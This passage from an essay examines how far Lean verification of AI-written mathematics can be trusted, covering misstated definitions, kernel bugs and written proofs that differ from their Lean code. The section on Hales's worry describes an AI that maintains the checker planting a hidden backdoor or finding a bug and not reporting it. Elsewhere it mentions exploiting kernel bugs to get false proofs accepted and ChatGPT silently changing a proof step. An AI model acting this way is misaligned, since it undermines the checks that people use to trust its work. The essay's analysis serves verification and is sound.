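Truncated subtraction is one of several traps of this kind. Lean functions must return something for every input, so the library often supplies a default value where a mathematician would say there is no answer. Bastounis and colleagues give the example of a definition of the smallest natural number with some property, when no number has that property. Lean returns 0, so anything the user then proves about "the smallest number" is about 0.

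Misleading notation can also make a false statement look proved. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, made the plus sign mean multiplication and got Lean to accept 1 + 0 = 0. The proof passed the usual checks, including `#print axioms`. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tried six tricks on tiny files, most of which seemed to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Listing the axioms or rechecking the proof exposed three. The other three relied on misleading definitions, and Sonny could catch them only by reading the code.

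### When the statement itself is long

Reading the statement can be a big job. Buzzard mentions a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry. The statement alone, without a proof, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions and supporting code beyond Mathlib.

The classification of finite simple groups lists all the finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite groups. The file with Axiom's statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. A reader can skip most of this code but needs to read the roughly 5,600 lines of definitions.

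Buzzard considers Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This makes some sense, though it sounds circular. The list includes 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. If Axiom's system had defined one of them incorrectly, the real group would probably be missing from the list. The statement would then be false, so nobody could prove it without exploiting a bug.

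The argument does not work for mistakes that would make the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition that accidentally let too many groups onto the list or made "simple" too narrow. Somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines to check for these.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the paper's main result. Buzzard counts around 38 such cases, or 13%, among the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, believes that the code for OpenAI's paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same limitation.

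OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so these gaps are not errors in the code. But they can mislead readers who see a Lean file next to a paper and assume that Lean has checked the result in its title.

Lean also cannot determine which version of a problem is worth solving, so a statement can match the official problem and still disappoint people. The Navier–Stokes problem is about whether the equations for fluid flow can "blow up", that is, allow infinitely fast flow. OpenAI's proof produces a blow-up with a carefully contrived external force. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official problem allows this, but most experts had been thinking about fluids with no such force, according to Howlett in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force.

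### Does the code prove the theorem?

Buzzard's other three questions are about the proof: whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem as stated, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean's official kernel.

*The Footprint Moved*, published on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes how the AI agents that write the site answered Buzzard's questions about the 26 Lean files behind its pages.

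Two of the files no longer compiled, because Lean had changed since the agents wrote them. If a proof compiles only under an old version of Lean, readers may be tempted to install that version, which still has its old kernel bugs. The kernel in Lean 4.32.1, for example, accepts Kumar's disproof of Collatz. Exporting the proof and running a newer checker on it should avoid these bugs.

To find out whether code proves the theorem as stated, a reader can look for `sorry` and unexpected axioms. The website's files had no `sorry` and no added axioms, but `#print axioms` now listed the axiom of choice for eight theorems described on their pages as not using it. Nobody had edited the proofs. A new release of Lean used a different proof of a routine fact from its own library, and that proof used the axiom.

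This was harmless, since most mathematicians accept the axiom of choice, but the agents also found a more misleading behavior in `lake check`. The command reports the axioms used anywhere in the exported files, including Lean's own library, so it listed all three standard axioms for a project whose only theorem used none. Running `#print axioms` on a particular theorem shows which axioms that theorem uses.

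People usually look for a kernel exploit by checking the proof with other kernels. The website's proofs passed all six checks that `lake check --paranoid` runs.

Their agreement is good evidence, but it doesn't fully answer Buzzard's question, because in July the official kernel and the old nanoda both accepted Kumar's false disproof. Con-leche's acceptance is stronger evidence than acceptance by just another checker, because its consistency proof covers bugs that nobody has found yet.

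A proof can also go wrong without any mistake in the statement or the kernel. Checking only for those mistakes would have missed Trail of Bits' false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

### Hales's worry about AI repairing the checker

Hales values mathematics above all for its reliability. Werner's translations reassure him somewhat about Lean's theory. He seems more concerned that AI systems now write proofs and also help maintain the program that checks them.

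Huxiu's *陶哲轩在“害怕”什么？* (2026), a Chinese news article about his post, relates this to what it calls the summer of Lean soundness bugs. According to the article, Hales sees great potential in AI-written formal proofs. But AI has already searched Lean's kernel for bugs, and he asks how anyone could show that it did not leave a hidden flaw, or even a backdoor, while finding or fixing bugs.

An AI system could do this by writing a repair with a new flaw, or by finding a bug and not reporting it. Human review is a reasonable defence against bad repairs, at least small ones. Breitner reviewed the first fix for #14576, for example. But reviewing repairs cannot reveal a bug that the system never reported.

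Con-leche, which de Moura announced six days after Hales's post, is a better answer, because a correct consistency proof rules out a backdoor in the checking algorithm, whatever its author intended. But Claude wrote that proof too, so people should read the consistency theorem itself carefully. If the theorem guarantees slightly less than they think, there could still be a backdoor.

### Does the written argument match?

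None of Buzzard's four questions is about whether the steps of the written proof match those of the Lean proof. Bastounis and colleagues think this match matters a great deal, because readers may take Lean's acceptance of the Lean proof as acceptance of the written one.

In their first, small example, they gave ChatGPT a bad proof that the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version. The proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. The theorem was true and the resulting Lean proof was valid, but the written proof was still wrong.

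They then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code and found two places where they differ. One is Lemma 8.6, which solves an equation for an unknown function, given a known function F. The lemma limits how large the solution's first m derivatives can be:

```
Written proof: uses the first m + 4 derivatives of F
Lean code:     uses the first m + 5 derivatives of F
```

The difference comes from how each proof adds up an infinite series. Both break F into waves, each with a frequency k. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has a strength of at most about 1/|k|^(m+4). Solving the equation can multiply this bound by |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m. That leaves 1/|k|³, and its sum over all frequencies is finite. The Lean proof uses a series with 1/|k|⁴ instead, so it needs one more derivative of F.

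The Lean estimate is therefore weaker than the written one. But F is smooth (it has derivatives of every order), so needing one more derivative is often harmless. The Lean proof evidently reaches its final theorem without the stronger estimate.

The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The written proof cites a known theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses simpler facts instead, possibly because they were easier to prove in Lean, and gets a different bound. A human expert might well have done the same.

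None of this refutes the formal theorem. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, and they take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen said in an interview that both versions may well solve the problem (Reed, 2026, *Anders Hansen spots m+4 to m+5 shift in Openai Navier-stokes Proof Error*). His co-author Circelli complained that formalisation "is trying to replace peer review".

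Reed's article of 8 October gives no reply from OpenAI. The company might say that its repository offers formalisations of the paper's "results", which need not follow the paper's proofs line by line. That would be a reasonable defence for the pressure bound, which is only a step in a proof, but a weaker one for Lemma 8.6, because a lemma is a result.

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in a mathematical text, even if it could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This is much less worrying than it sounds, because their example hides a very hard mathematical problem inside a definition, and human translators could not solve every such problem either. A translator that handled ordinary papers reliably and asked for help with the rest would be good enough.

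Their best practical evidence is Meta's textbook project, which Hales lists among the year's milestones. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user, looked through the formalised statements and could not find one without a fatal error. Meta had mainly used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful.

### What a written argument is for

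DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, criticising it and using it. They now call OpenAI's release of 722 papers industrial pollution because it uses up scarce human attention.

The Collatz episode gives them some support, since two checkers accepted the disproof and people had to find the error. But formal proofs can also reduce how much people need to read. A reader who only wants to know whether the classification theorem is true can read 5,600 lines of definitions and rely on the kernels to check the rest. Understanding why the theorem is true requires a readable argument, and a Lean proof that follows a different route is little evidence that this argument is correct.

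Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) take a milder view in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*. They would like to see formalisation on a very large scale, but expect lasting damage if people rush it.

### The Collatz repository

Kumar's project failed only on the last of Buzzard's questions, because its proof exploited a kernel bug. Nobody seems to have found a mistake in how the project defined the Collatz procedure.

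The project does not appear to have come with a written argument. Asking for one would have been a good test, because a real disproof would rest on some idea about halving and tripling numbers that Kumar or the model could have explained and readers could have looked for in the code. A cheat could have written a plausible argument about Collatz, but the Lean proof would not have followed it.

A mismatch is therefore worth investigating even for someone who cares only about the formal theorem. In the Navier–Stokes case, one mathematical argument had taken the place of another, while the Collatz proof contained no mathematical argument about the Collatz procedure.

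### Are misstatements or kernel bugs the bigger problem?

Nobody has counted errors systematically, but the known cases where Lean accepted something misleading fall into a rough pattern:

| Where the fault lay | Deliberate demonstrations | Ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Statement or definitions | The misstated Goldbach conjecture; the redefined plus sign | Errors in Meta's textbooks; thirteen overstated claims on Artificial Wasteland |
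| Lean, outside the kernel | Trail of Bits' proof of Fermat's Last Theorem | DeepSeek-Prover V2's hidden gaps |
| Kernel | Exploits of the bugs found in 2026 | None known, unless Kumar's disproof was an accident |

Artificial Wasteland is the most direct comparison, because its agents looked for both problems in the same files. They found no sign of a kernel exploit, but they did find thirteen statements on the site's pages that went beyond what the Lean files prove, and they listed twenty more for later attention. These counts come from AI agents' reading of one unusual website, so they are weak evidence about Lean proofs in general.

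The record probably understates the number of misstatements. Experts and AI systems searched the kernel intensively last summer, but people find misstatements by reading definitions slowly, and nobody has yet read most of the new definitions carefully.

Kernel bugs are also easier to recover from than mistaken definitions, because people can recheck old proofs with the repaired kernel. They have no similar way to check whether thousands of definitions mean what they were supposed to mean.

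For most AI-written mathematics, then, a reader with limited time should check the theorem's statement first. But when a person sets the statement in advance, as in a competition that uses Comparator, an AI system cannot make the theorem easier, and exploiting a bug in the checker is one of the few ways left to cheat.
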